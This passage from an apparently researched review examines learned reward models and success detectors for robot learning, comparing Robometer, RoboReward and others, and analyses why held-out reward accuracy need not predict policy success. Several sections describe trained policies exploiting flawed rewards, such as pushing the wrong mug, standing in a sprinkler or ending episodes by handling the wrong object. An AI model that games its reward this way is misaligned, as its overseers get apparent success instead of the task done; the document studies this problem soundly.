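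$$L_{\text{pref}} = \begin{cases} -\log p & \text{if the first video is better,}\\ -\log(1-p) & \text{if the second video is better.}\end{cases}$$

Some pairs contain a better and a worse attempt at the same task, and others contain a video and a rewound version of it. To teach the model to use the instruction, Liang and colleagues also pair videos of different tasks. They pick one of the two instructions at random, mark the matching video as better, and set the progress target for the other video to zero. In half of these pairs, both videos come from the same dataset, because otherwise the model could often find the matching video just by recognizing the laboratory.

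The ablations below use RBM-EVAL-OOD, the new recordings from three institutions. The gap is the average difference in final reward between successful and failed attempts.

| Version | Kendall's tau | VOC | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress without comparisons | 0.31 | 0.93 | 0.08 |
| Comparisons added, but no failed attempts | 0.54 | 0.95 | 0.24 |
| Full Robometer | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.32 |
| Without pairs of different tasks | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.26 |
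| Without rewound videos | 0.48 | 0.86 | 0.15 |
| Full training, but with a smaller transformer | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.02 |

Adding comparisons and failed attempts doubled tau but barely changed VOC. Rewinding made a large difference here too. Removing the pairs of different tasks had a smaller effect, but tau only compares attempts at the same task, so it can't measure how well the model tells tasks apart, which is the main thing those pairs are supposed to teach.

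In a more direct test, a model picks which of two new videos better fits an instruction. Robometer chose correctly 97.6% of the time when the videos showed different tasks, and 82.5% when they showed better and worse attempts at the same task. GPT-5 mini, which received only the final frame of each video, chose correctly 65.1% and 55.5% of the time, respectively.

The 97.6% is far higher than the 54% that Robometer scored when Liu and colleagues changed only the object in the instruction. The tests differ in form, since Liu and colleagues compared progress scores for one video under two instructions. But the main reason for the gap is probably that two tasks picked at random tend to differ in several ways at once, so a model can choose the right video without checking the object. Most of Robometer's training pairs are easy in the same way. Liang and colleagues deliberately included a dataset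 with similar objects in the same scene, such as a lighter and a darker tray on which to place a cube, but it contributed only 2,254 of about a million trajectories.

### What the smaller transformer shows about pretraining

The smaller transformer in the last row, which has a tau of 0.01, is an enlarged version of ReWiND's network. Liang and colleagues conclude from its failure that a large pretrained multimodal model is essential for rewards that generalize.

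The experiment changes too much at once to establish that. The replacement has about 500 million parameters, while the VLM has 4 billion. It still relies on pretraining, because it takes its inputs from two pretrained encoders, one for images and one for text. But those encoders are frozen, and the replacement was not pretrained on images and language together. It also receives the whole instruction as a single vector, which can lose detail.

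The replacement also shows signs of being a poor model. On the 17 Meta-World tasks from ReWiND's tests, its Pearson correlation with time was 0.63, while Zhang and colleagues had reported 0.83 for the original, which was smaller and trained on far less data. A lack of pretraining can't explain the drop, since both versions used frozen encoders. The larger network may have needed different settings, or the few Meta-World demonstrations may have had too little influence on training among a million other trajectories.

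A cleaner test would train the same 4-billion-parameter network from random weights. That network might well fail, but the lack of pretraining would then clearly be the reason. The current result shows only that a million robot trajectories didn't make this particular network competitive. Pretraining isn't sufficient either, since the same pretrained VLM reached a tau of only 0.31 without comparisons.

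### Competent behaviour, wrong task

A robot that smoothly picks up the wrong block is harder to catch than one that drops the right block, because nothing in its movement looks like a failure. Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues (2025), in *I-FailSense*, call this error semantic misalignment and built a training set entirely around it. They used CALVIN, a simulated benchmark of 34 manipulation tasks with about 150 demonstrations and 11 wordings per task, and sorted the tasks into six categories, such as lifting, rotating and pushing.

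Half of the examples pair a demonstration with its own instruction, and the other half pair it with a different instruction from the same category. A video of a robot lifting the red block may come with "lift the blue block", and a rotation to the right may come with a command to rotate the same block left. If the categories were equally large, an instruction picked at random from the other tasks would come from the same category only about one time in seven. The model also needs to recognize a task when it is reworded. The 11 wordings help with this because they show the model the same task in many forms, so it can't rely on an exact match.

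The detector starts from PaliGemma 2, a VLM with 3 billion parameters. Grislain and colleagues first trained it to answer "success" or "fail", then froze it and attached three small classifiers to layers at different depths. The VLM's answer counts as two votes and each classifier's as one, so the VLM's answer is final unless all three classifiers give the opposite answer.

The detector reached 90% accuracy on the simulated data, where guessing would give 50%. On real-robot videos it reached 74%, after further training that updated only the small classifiers. It also transferred to AHA, a dataset from another simulator in which most failures are control errors, such as a bad grasp. Although it was trained only on competent behaviour, it was 19 percentage points more accurate there than a VLM-based detector trained on control errors. Learning to check for small differences between an instruction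 and a video apparently helps detect control errors too.

### When the wrong instruction is true

In all these methods, as with LOReL's swaps, the instruction treated as wrong may actually be true of the video. It may paraphrase the correct instruction or be implied by it. For example, any video that fulfils "push the black mug right" also fulfils "move the black mug".

How much this matters depends on how often it happens. If a certain combination of behaviour and command occurs $a$ times as a success and $b$ times as a failure, the score that minimizes the cross-entropy is

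$$R = \frac{a}{a+b}.$$

Suppose training draws one swapped video for each true video of the crowd workers' command "open left drawer". Of the roughly 5,900 annotations with a different wording, 140 are "open the left drawer", so about 2.4% of the swapped videos would be false failures from this source. The best score for a correct video would then be $1/1.024$, or 0.98, so the damage is negligible. Near-misses, such as other videos of drawers, are more instructive than random swaps but more likely to be false failures. If the swaps came only from videos of drawers and a third of those showed the left drawer opening, the best score would be 0.75.

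Nair and colleagues accept the false labels. This may be riskier than it looks in their simulation, because the script wrote each label by joining a phrase for every object that moved. An episode labelled "open drawer and move black mug right" fulfils "move black mug right", but the swap rule allows it to be used as an example of failing that command because the two strings differ.

ReWiND and Robometer also rely largely on chance to avoid treating a video as a mismatch for an instruction it fulfils. ReWiND samples what it calls unrelated videos, and Robometer requires only that the two instructions be distinct. Such mistakes do fairly little harm to Robometer's comparison loss. If both videos fulfil the chosen instruction, each is equally likely to be labelled "better", so the errors cancel out and the model learns to give the two videos equal chances. Errors in the progress target don't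 cancel out, because it sets every frame of a correct video to zero, which pulls the score down.

Grislain and colleagues run a greater risk of labeling paraphrases as failures because they draw the new instruction from the same category as the original. Their definition excludes the original instruction but not the ten other wordings of the same task. If their program followed that definition literally and the categories were equally large, about 16% of the failures would be mislabeled paraphrases. A perfect detector would then score only about 92% on a test built the same way, so the reported 90% doesn't rule out this error. They presumably meant to choose a different task, as they do in all their examples.

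RoboReward has the most thorough safeguards. Lee and colleagues tell the planning model that a new command must not follow from the original one or be easier than it, which excludes "move the black mug". The command must also not be satisfied already at the start of the video, which excludes "put the white mug on the table". The validation step then rejects commands whose grade doesn't fit. These steps make the pipeline too slow to provide rewards while a robot is learning, so Lee and colleagues use it only to prepare training data. The same model, GPT-5 mini, describes the video, plans the new commands and checks the results, so if it misreads the video in the first step, it may make the same mistake in the last. People checked the labels in the test set, but not the 45,072 examples in the training set.

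## Why held-out accuracy need not predict policy success

A reward model can do well on held-out videos and still train a bad policy. To get from "this model is 90% accurate on the test set" to "a policy trained on it will succeed", one has to assume three things:

1. The behaviours in the test resemble those the policy will produce.
2. All errors cost the same.
3. The reward is the only obstacle to learning.

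Each assumption often fails. A less accurate reward model can also train an equally good policy, because some errors are harmless.

### Training changes the behaviour

A test set is a fixed collection of attempts, but training shifts a policy towards attempts that the reward model scores highly, including some that it overrates. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) describes the simplest case, in which the learned reward is the true reward plus independent noise. The noise averages zero over all attempts but is positive on average among the highest-scoring ones. If the true reward and the noise are normally distributed and have equal variance, attempts that score two points above the mean have a true reward only one point above it on average.

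A reward model can have excellent test results and still train a poor policy. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) found this in models with test accuracy as high as 99.5%, because policy training led to behaviour that was unlike the reward models' training data and that the models overrated. Gumbsch and colleagues saw a VLM's predicted reward rise throughout training while the policy never completed the task.

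*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025), cited in *CriticHack*, shows formally that low training error in a reward model does not guarantee low regret in the policy trained on it. Regret is the gap between the best achievable true reward and the true reward of the trained policy.

A small example shows how this can happen. Let each episode consist of one behaviour $b$ with a true reward $R(b)$ between 0 and 1, and let $D(b)$ be the share of the test data that shows $b$. The average error of a learned reward $\hat R$ is

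$$\varepsilon = \sum_b D(b)\,\lvert \hat R(b) - R(b)\rvert .$$

Suppose the command is "push the black mug right", and 1% of the videos show a push of the white mug. The reward model wrongly gives those videos a reward of 1, gives real successes 0.99 and scores everything else correctly. Its average error is below 0.02. But the policy with the highest learned reward always pushes the white mug, so its regret is 1, the maximum. The example requires only that the overrated behaviour is rare in the data and that training finds the policy the learned reward favours most.

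If every possible behaviour makes up at least a share $d$ of the data, a low enough average error $\varepsilon$ guarantees low regret, because regret can't exceed $\varepsilon/d$. With $d = 0.001$, keeping regret below 0.1 requires an average error below 0.0001. But a robot arm can do far more than a thousand different things, so $d$ would be even smaller, and it is zero if the data omit any of them. The guarantee is therefore of little practical use.

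Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove a bound that depends on how far the policy has moved. They start from a base policy $\pi_0$, under which the learned and true rewards have a correlation $r > 0$. For any policy $\pi$ that stays within the situations and actions that $\pi_0$ sometimes produces,

$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_0,R)}{\sigma_R} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{J(\pi,\hat R)-J(\pi_0,\hat R)}{\sigma_{\hat R}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

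Here $J$ is the average discounted reward, and each $\sigma$ is a standard deviation under the base policy. $\chi^2$ measures how differently the two policies divide their time among situations and actions. Suppose the new policy spends all its time in situations that took up half of the base policy's time, in the same relative proportions as the base policy. Then $\chi^2 = 1$, and with a correlation of 0.9, a rise in learned reward of more than 0.44 standard deviations guarantees that true reward has improved. If those situations took up only 1% of the base policy's time, $\chi^2 = 99$ and the guarantee requires a rise of more than 4.3 standard deviations.

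In one test environment, a robot waters tomatoes in a grid world. The flawed reward function also gives the robot credit for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear watered. Under the base policy, this flawed reward correlates with the true one. Optimizing it without a penalty cut the true reward from 5.86 to 2.35, while optimizing it with a penalty on $\chi^2$ raised the true reward to 9.17. A camera-based reward model has the same weakness if it can give high reward when a task only looks complete.

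### Which failures become more common

Practical training usually stops well short of the highest-scoring policy. *CriticHack* considers a policy that maximizes the expected reward minus $\beta$ times its KL divergence from the initial policy $\pi_0$, a measure of how far it has departed from $\pi_0$. The solution multiplies the probability of each attempt $\tau$ by a factor that grows with its reward:

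$$\pi(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}.$$

The table applies this formula to invented scores for "push the black mug right", with $\beta = 0.2$:

| Outcome | Score | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The black mug moves right | 0.9 | 5% | 40% |
| The white mug moves right | 0.8 | 10% | 48% |
| The arm misses both mugs | 0.1 | 85% | 12% |

This reward model ranks every success above every failure, yet training makes the wrong push almost five times as common. When optimization is weak, an outcome becomes more common if its mean score exceeds the average score of the attempts it can replace. Here that average is 0.21, because most early attempts miss. With stronger optimization ($\beta = 0.05$), the correct push reaches 79%. If the white mug scored 0.95 instead, stronger optimization would favour the wrong push.

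*CriticHack* measured this pattern with real reward models, on a task where the robot could open the wrong drawer. Anyone tracking only the success rate would have seen it rise.

### The cost of different errors

Take a success detector that accepts 90% of successes and wrongly accepts 10% of failures. Its balanced accuracy is 90%. If the policy succeeds in a share $s$ of its attempts, the share of rewards that it deserves is

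$$\frac{0.9\,s}{0.9\,s + 0.1\,(1-s)}.$$

This is 90% at $s = 0.5$, but $0.045/0.14$, or 32%, at $s = 0.05$. A test with equal numbers of successes and failures gives the higher figure, while a policy that is just starting to learn gets the lower one.

A majority of undeserved rewards doesn't have to stop learning. Each success still earns a reward nine times as often as each failure. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse this for GRPO, an algorithm that compares several attempts at the same prompt and is common in training language models. In their simplified model, the share of failures $p$ changes at the rate

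$$\dot p = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2,$$

where $\eta$ sets the learning speed, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards, and $J$ now stands for the share of successes accepted minus the share of failures accepted. As long as $J$ is positive, failures die out eventually, and errors only affect how long this takes. If $J$ is negative, failures take over. Rad and colleagues found the same boundary at $J = 0$ when they trained a language model to write Python with artificially corrupted rewards.

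The next table uses their formula to compare three detectors with a perfect one. It gives each detector's speed as a percentage of the perfect detector's speed at the same success rate.

| Detector | Rewards deserved at 5% success | Speed at 5% success | Speed at 50% | Speed at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 90% of successes and 10% of failures | 32% | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Accepts all successes and 10% of failures | 34% | 56% | 90% | 95% |
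| Accepts 90% of successes and no failures | 100% | 95% | 90% | 56% |

Early in training, false positives do much more harm than false negatives, because the policy fails so often and each failure could be mistaken for a success. Late in training, the reverse is true. The last two detectors both have a balanced accuracy of 95%, so this metric can't be used to choose between them for a policy early in training.

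In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave agents in three difficult games extra rewards based on how similar their behaviour was to the instructions. In Minigrid, a grid world, these agents scored 12.4 and 19.4, compared with 24.9 for an agent with no extra reward. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents earned rewards even for falling off cliffs.

Huang and colleagues also used artificial rewards to test the two kinds of error separately. One version removed some deserved rewards, and the other added small rewards in places that didn't deserve them. The added rewards did more damage. The comparison isn't quite even, because removing a tenth of the deserved rewards may affect far fewer places than adding rewards across a tenth of the map. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that the very sparse rewards in their tasks may exaggerate the harm.

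Their remedy gives a reward only once, when similarity exceeds a strict threshold, and reduces it if the same instruction seems to be fulfilled too often. This raised the result in Minigrid from 12.4 to 37.5, but the same agent did worse in Crafter, the third game. *VLAW* (2026) applies a strict threshold to robot attempts, accepting one only if the VLM's probability of "yes" exceeds 0.8.

*Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) reports the opposite problem. False negatives significantly impeded agents whose reward model learned to distinguish their behaviour from demonstrations. Such a model treats the agent's behaviour as negative even when the agent succeeds, so it makes more errors as the agent improves. This result fits the last column of the table, although the formula comes from a different algorithm.

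### Random errors and blind spots

Rad and colleagues' result depends on errors being equally likely for every failure. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested random errors by training an 8-billion-parameter language model to program. Each time a problem came up in training, there was a fixed chance that all its test results would be inverted. With inversion rates up to 20%, final scores were within one percentage point of the 89% reached with correct rewards, although the confidence intervals allow for losses of about four points.

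The pattern of errors mattered even when the error rate was the same. With 10% of results inverted, the best scores were about 89% when errors affected whole groups of attempts and 85% to 86% when they affected attempts individually. Neither pattern included a kind of failure that the reward model accepts every time.

Such a blind spot can change which policy earns the most reward. The earlier detector, which accepts 90% of successes and 10% of failures, might accept every push of the white mug and reject every other failure. Its balanced accuracy would still be 90%, and 32% of the initial rewards would still be deserved. But pushing the white mug would always earn a reward, while pushing the black mug would earn one only 90% of the time, so the best policy for this reward would always push the white mug.

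A trained reward model is probably closer to this case than to random inversion, because it tends to repeat its mistakes on similar videos. Researchers can't distinguish the two cases by test-set accuracy unless they also break down the failures by type.

### Rewards that the agent never earns

A correct reward at the goal doesn't help an agent that never gets there. If a robot completes a task by chance once in 10,000 attempts, it has about a 90% chance of failing all of its first 1,000. A perfect success detector would then return 1,000 zeros, leaving the robot nothing to learn from.

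Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, trained a small language model to find paths through a graph. The reward was always correct, but the model never solved the hard version under any of four training methods, including some designed to give credit for intermediate steps. Adding easier graphs to the training data let it solve the hard version with no change to the reward. The choice of easier graphs mattered, because those with only two branches taught the model to explore two branches and give up.

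Robots have the same problem. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) reports near-zero success in simulation after several million steps when a pretrained robot policy skipped an initial stage of imitating demonstrations of the task. Planning doesn't avoid the problem. In *Improving Pre-Trained Vision-Language-Action Policies with Model-Based Search* (2025), searching over possible actions considerably improved weak policies but found no solution in the available time when the underlying policy failed entirely.

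Even a reward model that ranks all attempts correctly can give a policy too weak a signal to learn quickly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that training is slow if the policy's likely outputs get nearly equal rewards. The time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the variance of the rewards under the initial policy. For example, if a model correctly ranks three early attempts to push the mug but scores them 0.010, 0.011 and 0.012, while a full push scores 1, a policy that never makes a full push learns very little from those scores. Razin and colleagues also show that a much less accurate reward model can train a policy faster if its rewards vary more.

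### Errors that do no harm

Besides constant shifts in episodes of equal length, errors in situations that no good policy visits can be harmless, provided they are in the right direction. Suppose the learned reward $\hat R$ is exact wherever the best policy $\pi^*$ goes and is never too high anywhere else. With $J$ again the average reward of a policy, every policy $\pi$ then satisfies

$$J(\pi,\hat R) \le J(\pi,R) \le J(\pi^*,R) = J(\pi^*,\hat R),$$

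so $\pi^*$ is still the best policy. Such a reward could be badly wrong about most attempts in a test set. Overrating a situation is different, because it can attract the policy even if no good policy would go there. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) describes methods that exploit this asymmetry when learning from recorded data. They deliberately use a low estimate of each option's reward, and their guarantee then suffers only from underestimating the best policy.

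Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) show in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that some reward errors help training. In one of their examples, the best answer has a true reward of 1, a mediocre answer 0.8 and all others −1. If the mediocre answer is much more likely at first, the policy concentrates on it when trained on the true reward, and training stalls for a long time. Wrongly scoring the mediocre answer −1 lets the policy move straight to the best answer.

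They found a similar effect when a language model had to satisfy two constraints at once. Giving half the reward for each constraint could lead the model to learn only the easier one, while rewarding it only for satisfying both taught it both. Lee and colleagues, by contrast, found that robots learn faster from progress scores. The results may differ because half a push is on the way to a full push, while satisfying one constraint may bring the model no closer to satisfying the other. The theory in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* also predicts less stalling when mediocre and good outputs are similar.

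Shang and colleagues also prove that errors on improbable outputs have a negligible effect. This appears to contradict the white-mug example, but their result covers only a limited training time. The initial probability below which an output's errors are negligible shrinks exponentially as that time grows, so an error too rare to matter in a short run may decide the outcome of a longer one.

### Rewording, new objects and new scenes

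Rewording a command can cause false positives or false negatives, but changes of meaning are more likely to cause false positives. When Huang and colleagues negated an instruction or reversed the behaviour, their reward models still gave high scores to the mismatched pairs of instruction and behaviour.

We can only infer how this affects training. A policy is usually trained on a task with one wording, so an error caused by that wording recurs in every episode and can act as a blind spot. Using a new paraphrase in each episode should make such errors more random and therefore less harmful. The experiments with random errors support this only indirectly, because they used language models and programming tasks.

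The best-documented error with new objects is a false positive, in which the robot acts on the wrong object and gets a high score. Liu and colleagues measured this error on finished videos, and *CriticHack* measured its growth during training. The error may be worse when the requested object is also new to the policy. A robot that has practised only with the black mug will probably reach for it when asked to push a teapot. One of the policy's most common failures would then be the one the reward model is most likely to accept. This combination is plausible, but *CriticHack* did not test it, since its objects were of familiar kinds.

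New scenes can cause false positives or false negatives. With altered images, Luo's detector made only false negatives. In Minigrid, agents often reached the goal without receiving a reward, which Huang and colleagues attribute to abstract graphics unlike the VLM's training data. In a real-robot example from Lee and colleagues, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave a successful drawer opening only 2 out of 5. For the reasons above, such false negatives should mostly slow learning, but they are serious when success is rare. If the policy succeeds once in 100 attempts and the detector rejects half of the successes, the first reward takes about 200 attempts on average.

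VLMs in FailBench were biased towards answering "success", so false positives are more likely when the new view leaves the outcome unclear. A policy trained on these judgments could learn to make the outcome unclear, for example by leaving its arm between the camera and the mug. FailBench tested VLMs on finished attempts and didn't train a policy on their judgments, so its results can't show whether this happens.

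## Policy success measured against reward accuracy

Several teams have measured both the accuracy of a reward model and the success of policies trained on it. In most of their experiments, the more accurate model also produced the better policy. But a typical experiment compares only two or three models on a few tasks, and the result depends heavily on how the agent uses the reward. For example, a planner with a map can tolerate reward errors that ruin learning for an exploring agent.

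### The same reward for a planner and a learning agent

Fu and colleagues inferred a reward from demonstrations and tested it in new simulated houses, where a planner with a complete map reached a 36.4% success rate. They then gave the same reward to DQN, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that has to find rewards by trial and error. The agent knew its position, its orientation and whether it was holding an object. It took some actions at random to explore, and it had 30 steps to complete a task.

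Random actions almost never complete a task in a house, so Fu and colleagues also ran a version with reward shaping. This adds a term to the reward:

$$r(s,a) + \gamma V(s') - V(s),$$

where $V(s)$ is the highest total reward that the agent can still obtain from state $s$. Terms of this form leave the best policy unchanged, as described earlier, but this one makes that policy much easier to find. If $V$ is exact for the reward $r$, the whole expression is zero for the best action and negative for any worse one, so the agent only has to look one step ahead. Computing $V$ again requires a map, so shaping of this kind wouldn't be available in an unmapped house.

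The table gives success rates for two rewards. The second reward comes from the network that Fu and colleagues trained directly on the correct reward values.

| Reward and houses | Exact planner | DQN with shaping | DQN alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred from demonstrations, training tasks | 66.9% | 12.9% | 8.0% |
| Inferred from demonstrations, new houses | 36.4% | 14.9% | 8.0% |
| Trained on correct values, training tasks | 86.1% | 54.7% | 7.5% |
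| Trained on correct values, new houses | 65.7% | 57.5% | 9.2% |

With shaping, the agent's success rate fell from 65.7% to 57.5% in new houses when it used the more accurate reward, and by more than half when it used the inferred reward. Without shaping, the agent rarely reached the goal with either reward, so the choice between them made little difference.

Fu and colleagues attribute the difference to small, spurious variations in the inferred reward. A planner ignores them if the reward at the goal is large enough, but an exploring agent may never find the large reward and follows the small ones. Suppose a fruit bowl 20 steps away gives a reward of 10, and a tile near the start wrongly gives 0.2 per step. With their discount factor of 0.99, the discounted reward is 8.2 for reaching the bowl and 5.2 for standing on the tile for 30 steps. The planner therefore goes to the bowl, but an agent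 that has never found the bowl learns to stay on the tile.

Shaping should have reduced this problem for both rewards, but it helped the inferred reward surprisingly little. The choice of $V$ may explain this. Fu and colleagues don't specify whether they computed it from the learned reward or the correct one. If they used the correct one, the learned reward's errors would have been added to otherwise perfect guidance. Delaying a reward of 10 by one step reduces its discounted value by at most 0.1 at this discount factor, so an error only slightly larger than that could make the policy prefer a detour.

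With the inferred reward and shaping, the learning agent's success rate was about as low on the training tasks (12.9%) as in new houses (14.9%), so poor generalization can't explain its low success. Testing the reward in new houses would not have revealed the problem, because the errors that mislead an exploring agent were already present in the training houses.

Fu and colleagues also tried AGILE, which had solved almost every task in Bahdanau and colleagues' small grid world. In new houses, its success rate was 15.1%, and it never completed a task that involved moving an object. The houses are much larger than the grid world, so an agent finds far fewer rewards by chance.

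### Using a reward model to select demonstrations

In filtered behaviour cloning, a policy learns to imitate only the recorded demonstrations that a success detector accepts. Du and colleagues tried this with their robot arm and gears, using Flamingo as the detector. The resulting policies succeeded in 55% to 75% of 20 attempts, depending on the task.

For inserting the large gear, Du and colleagues also trained a policy on the demonstrations accepted by the purpose-built detector. They tested both policies 100 times each in a harder setting, where earlier attempts could have left other gears on the pegs. The policy trained on Flamingo's selection succeeded 30% of the time, and the one trained on the purpose-built detector's selection succeeded 33% of the time. The detectors' balanced accuracies were 95.0% for Flamingo and 99.1% for the purpose-built detector, so Flamingo's error rate was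 more than five times as high. Du and colleagues call the result preliminary evidence that such a difference in accuracy has little effect on the policy.

The evidence is weak even for that, because with 100 attempts per policy, the three-point difference has a standard error of almost seven points. The purpose-built detector's policy could be anywhere from about 10 points worse to 16 points better. The experiment also didn't include a policy trained on all the demonstrations, so it can't show whether filtering helped at all.

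A detector's errors also have little chance to do harm when it only filters demonstrations. Human operators recorded the demonstrations, so the policy couldn't drift towards new behaviour that the detector overrated. A false negative only discarded a usable demonstration, and Du and colleagues had 101,789 recordings across the six tasks. The recordings came from the usual camera, where both detectors were accurate. Filtering recordings from the back camera would have been a much better test of whether accuracy in a new view matters for the policy, because the purpose-built detector was close to chance there on this task and Flamingo wasn't.

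Selecting the right training data mattered more when Liang and colleagues had less of it. They recorded a two-armed robot 50 times as it carried out five tasks in random order, and did not label the parts of each recording. They used Robometer and several alternatives to select the 100 segments that best matched an instruction, then trained a pretrained policy on each method's selection. On the two tasks tested, stirring a pot and opening a red drawer, the policy trained on Robometer's selections had on average 4.5 times the success rate of the policy trained on the best alternative's.

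Some of the alternatives also found many segments of the right task, but more of these segments showed failed or clumsy attempts, and the policy learned from those too. The share of relevant segments therefore predicted policy success poorly. With only 100 segments, each bad one also has more influence than it would among thousands of demonstrations.

Liang and colleagues found a similar pattern with offline reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from a fixed set of scored recordings. One task was to put bread in an oven, with 30 successful and 45 failed recordings from a type of arm absent from Robometer's training data. Averaged over two such tasks, policies trained on Robometer's scores had 2.4 times the success rate of those trained with the best alternative. Policies trained on scores from RoboReward's 4-billion-parameter version did about as well as policies trained with a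 reward given only at the end of successful recordings. Liang and colleagues attribute this to RoboReward's coarse five-level grades and to the high grades it often gave poor attempts.

### Versions of the same model in simulation

Lee and colleagues report the best-known figure for the relation between reward accuracy and policy success, a correlation of 0.83. They trained a VLM, Qwen2.5-VL, to grade simulated episodes on their five-level scale and saved checkpoints during training. They measured the error of each checkpoint, and of the original model, on held-out episodes of the three tasks, then used each model as the reward to improve a policy that had already learned from demonstrations.

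A correlation of 0.83 means a straight line through the points accounts for about 69% of the variation in success. One extreme point can produce a correlation this strong. If five trained versions have errors of 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.50, and their policies succeed 80%, 90%, 70%, 90% and 80% of the time, the correlation between accuracy and success is zero. Adding an untrained model with an error of 1.5 and a success rate of 30% raises it to 0.93. Lee and colleagues don't report the correlation without the original model, so the figure may reflect the benefit of training more than small differences between good models.

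The versions were also closely related. An early version of a model is likely to be worse than a later one at almost everything, including whatever matters most to the policy, so almost any measure of accuracy would correlate with success. Two models with different training data or architectures, however, can have the same average error but make their errors on entirely different attempts. The held-out episodes showed the same three tasks in the same simulator, with no new commands, objects or scenes.

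In a related experiment, Liang and colleagues trained three versions of Robometer on part of the simulated LIBERO data and tested them on 90 LIBERO tasks that were not in the training data. The table gives each version's VOC, Kendall's tau and gap in final reward between successes and failures.

| Version | VOC | Kendall's tau | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.11 |
| With comparisons between videos | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.22 |
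| With comparisons and failed attempts | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.46 |

Policies were trained from scratch on two of the 90 tasks, closing a drawer and closing a microwave, with five runs per reward. They learned fastest with the last version of the reward model, needing a quarter to a half as much practice as with a reward for success alone. This supports the claim that reward models with better test results produce better policies on tasks the models hadn't seen. But the last version had the best result on all three measures, so the experiment can't show which of them matters.

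Liang and colleagues chose the two tasks because an agent rewarded only for success eventually solves them almost every time. That choice let them compare learning speeds but excluded tasks like the ones Fu and colleagues set in houses, where the agent may never reach the goal.

### Three sources of reward on a real robot

Lee and colleagues also trained policies on a real WidowX arm, with rewards from a person, from RoboReward 8B or from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model trained for reasoning about robots. The two tasks were moving a toy monkey onto a towel and pulling open a drawer. Neither the tasks nor their settings were in the training data. Each policy trained for 6,000 steps, or at least 86 episodes, and received its reward at the end of each episode.

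The last column gives each model's mean absolute error (MAE) on RoboRewardBench. The success rates come from 20 trials each.

| Source of reward | Move the monkey | Open the drawer | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | 5% | 10% | |
| Person | 75% | 90% | |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% | 0.665 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% | 0.906 |

RoboReward clearly trained a better policy than Gemini on the monkey task, with 10 successes to Gemini's 2, a difference unlikely to be chance. The person's rewards led to 15 successes, but that lead over RoboReward could easily be chance. The rewards also differed in form, because the person gave a 1 or a 0 while the models gave grades from 1 to 5.

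In one of the errors described earlier, Gemini mistook a toy held above the towel for one already placed and gave the attempt the top grade. If this happened often, releasing the toy would have added little to the policy's reward. The policy succeeded in only one of 20 attempts before training, so true successes would at first have been too rare to outweigh many such errors.

Lee and colleagues point out that the two models rank in the same order on the benchmark and on the robot. With only two models, the orders would agree half the time by chance. RoboReward had also been trained on 3,826 examples from the same type of arm, so the robot experiments tested it on new tasks but not on a new type of arm.

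Lee and colleagues didn't train a policy with GPT-5 mini, but doing so would have made the comparison more informative. On the benchmark's WidowX recordings, GPT-5 mini's MAE was 0.530, compared with 0.770 for RoboReward 8B and 1.000 for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. GPT-5 mini should have trained the best policy of the three if accuracy on the same type of robot predicts policy success, whereas RoboReward 8B should have won narrowly if the overall score is the better guide.

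### Counting wrong rewards during training

Liang and colleagues compared Robometer with the 4-billion-parameter version of RoboReward on a Franka arm at a cluttered table. The robot had to take a bowl out of a tall dish rack and put it on the table. The pretrained policy did this 20% of the time. After about 40 minutes of practice, its success rate rose to 85% with Robometer and to 55% with RoboReward.

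The reward models also decided when an attempt had succeeded, which ended the episode. Liang and colleagues counted how often these decisions were right during training:

| Reward model | Correct success verdicts | False success verdicts | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 18 | 0 | 85% |
| RoboReward 4B | 6 | 45 | 55% |

RoboReward often gave its top grade when the robot handled an object other than the bowl. The episode then ended early, and the policy learned to repeat the mistake.

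The rest of the reward made such errors worse. At every step before success, the robot received −1 plus the model's score, which was between 0 and 1. With a steady score of 0.3, the reward was −0.7 per step. If the model falsely detected success at step 60, the robot would avoid the 180 steps left before the timeout at step 240, and with them a total penalty of 126 points before discounting. The robot therefore had an incentive to handle the wrong object just to end the episode, in addition to the high score for doing so.

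The policy improved with RoboReward even though 88% of the reward model's success verdicts were wrong. This fits the previous section's argument that a policy can still learn when most of its rewards are undeserved, as long as real successes earn rewards more reliably than failures do. The graded scores before the end of each episode may also have helped.

Incorrect grades did more harm in a two-stage task, in which the robot had to put corn in a pot and then put the lid on. The reward model's grade determined when the first stage counted as complete. The pretrained policy often dropped the corn beside the pot, and RoboReward often gave this the top grade, so the robot moved on to the lid. After training with RoboReward, the robot still dropped corn in various parts of the dish rack. Its success rate stayed at 20% with RoboReward but rose to 70% with Robometer.

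Liang and colleagues summarize the two tasks as a 2.5-fold advantage for Robometer, which is the average of the two ratios, 1.5 and 3.5. Dividing the average success rates, 77.5% and 37.5%, gives an advantage of about twofold.

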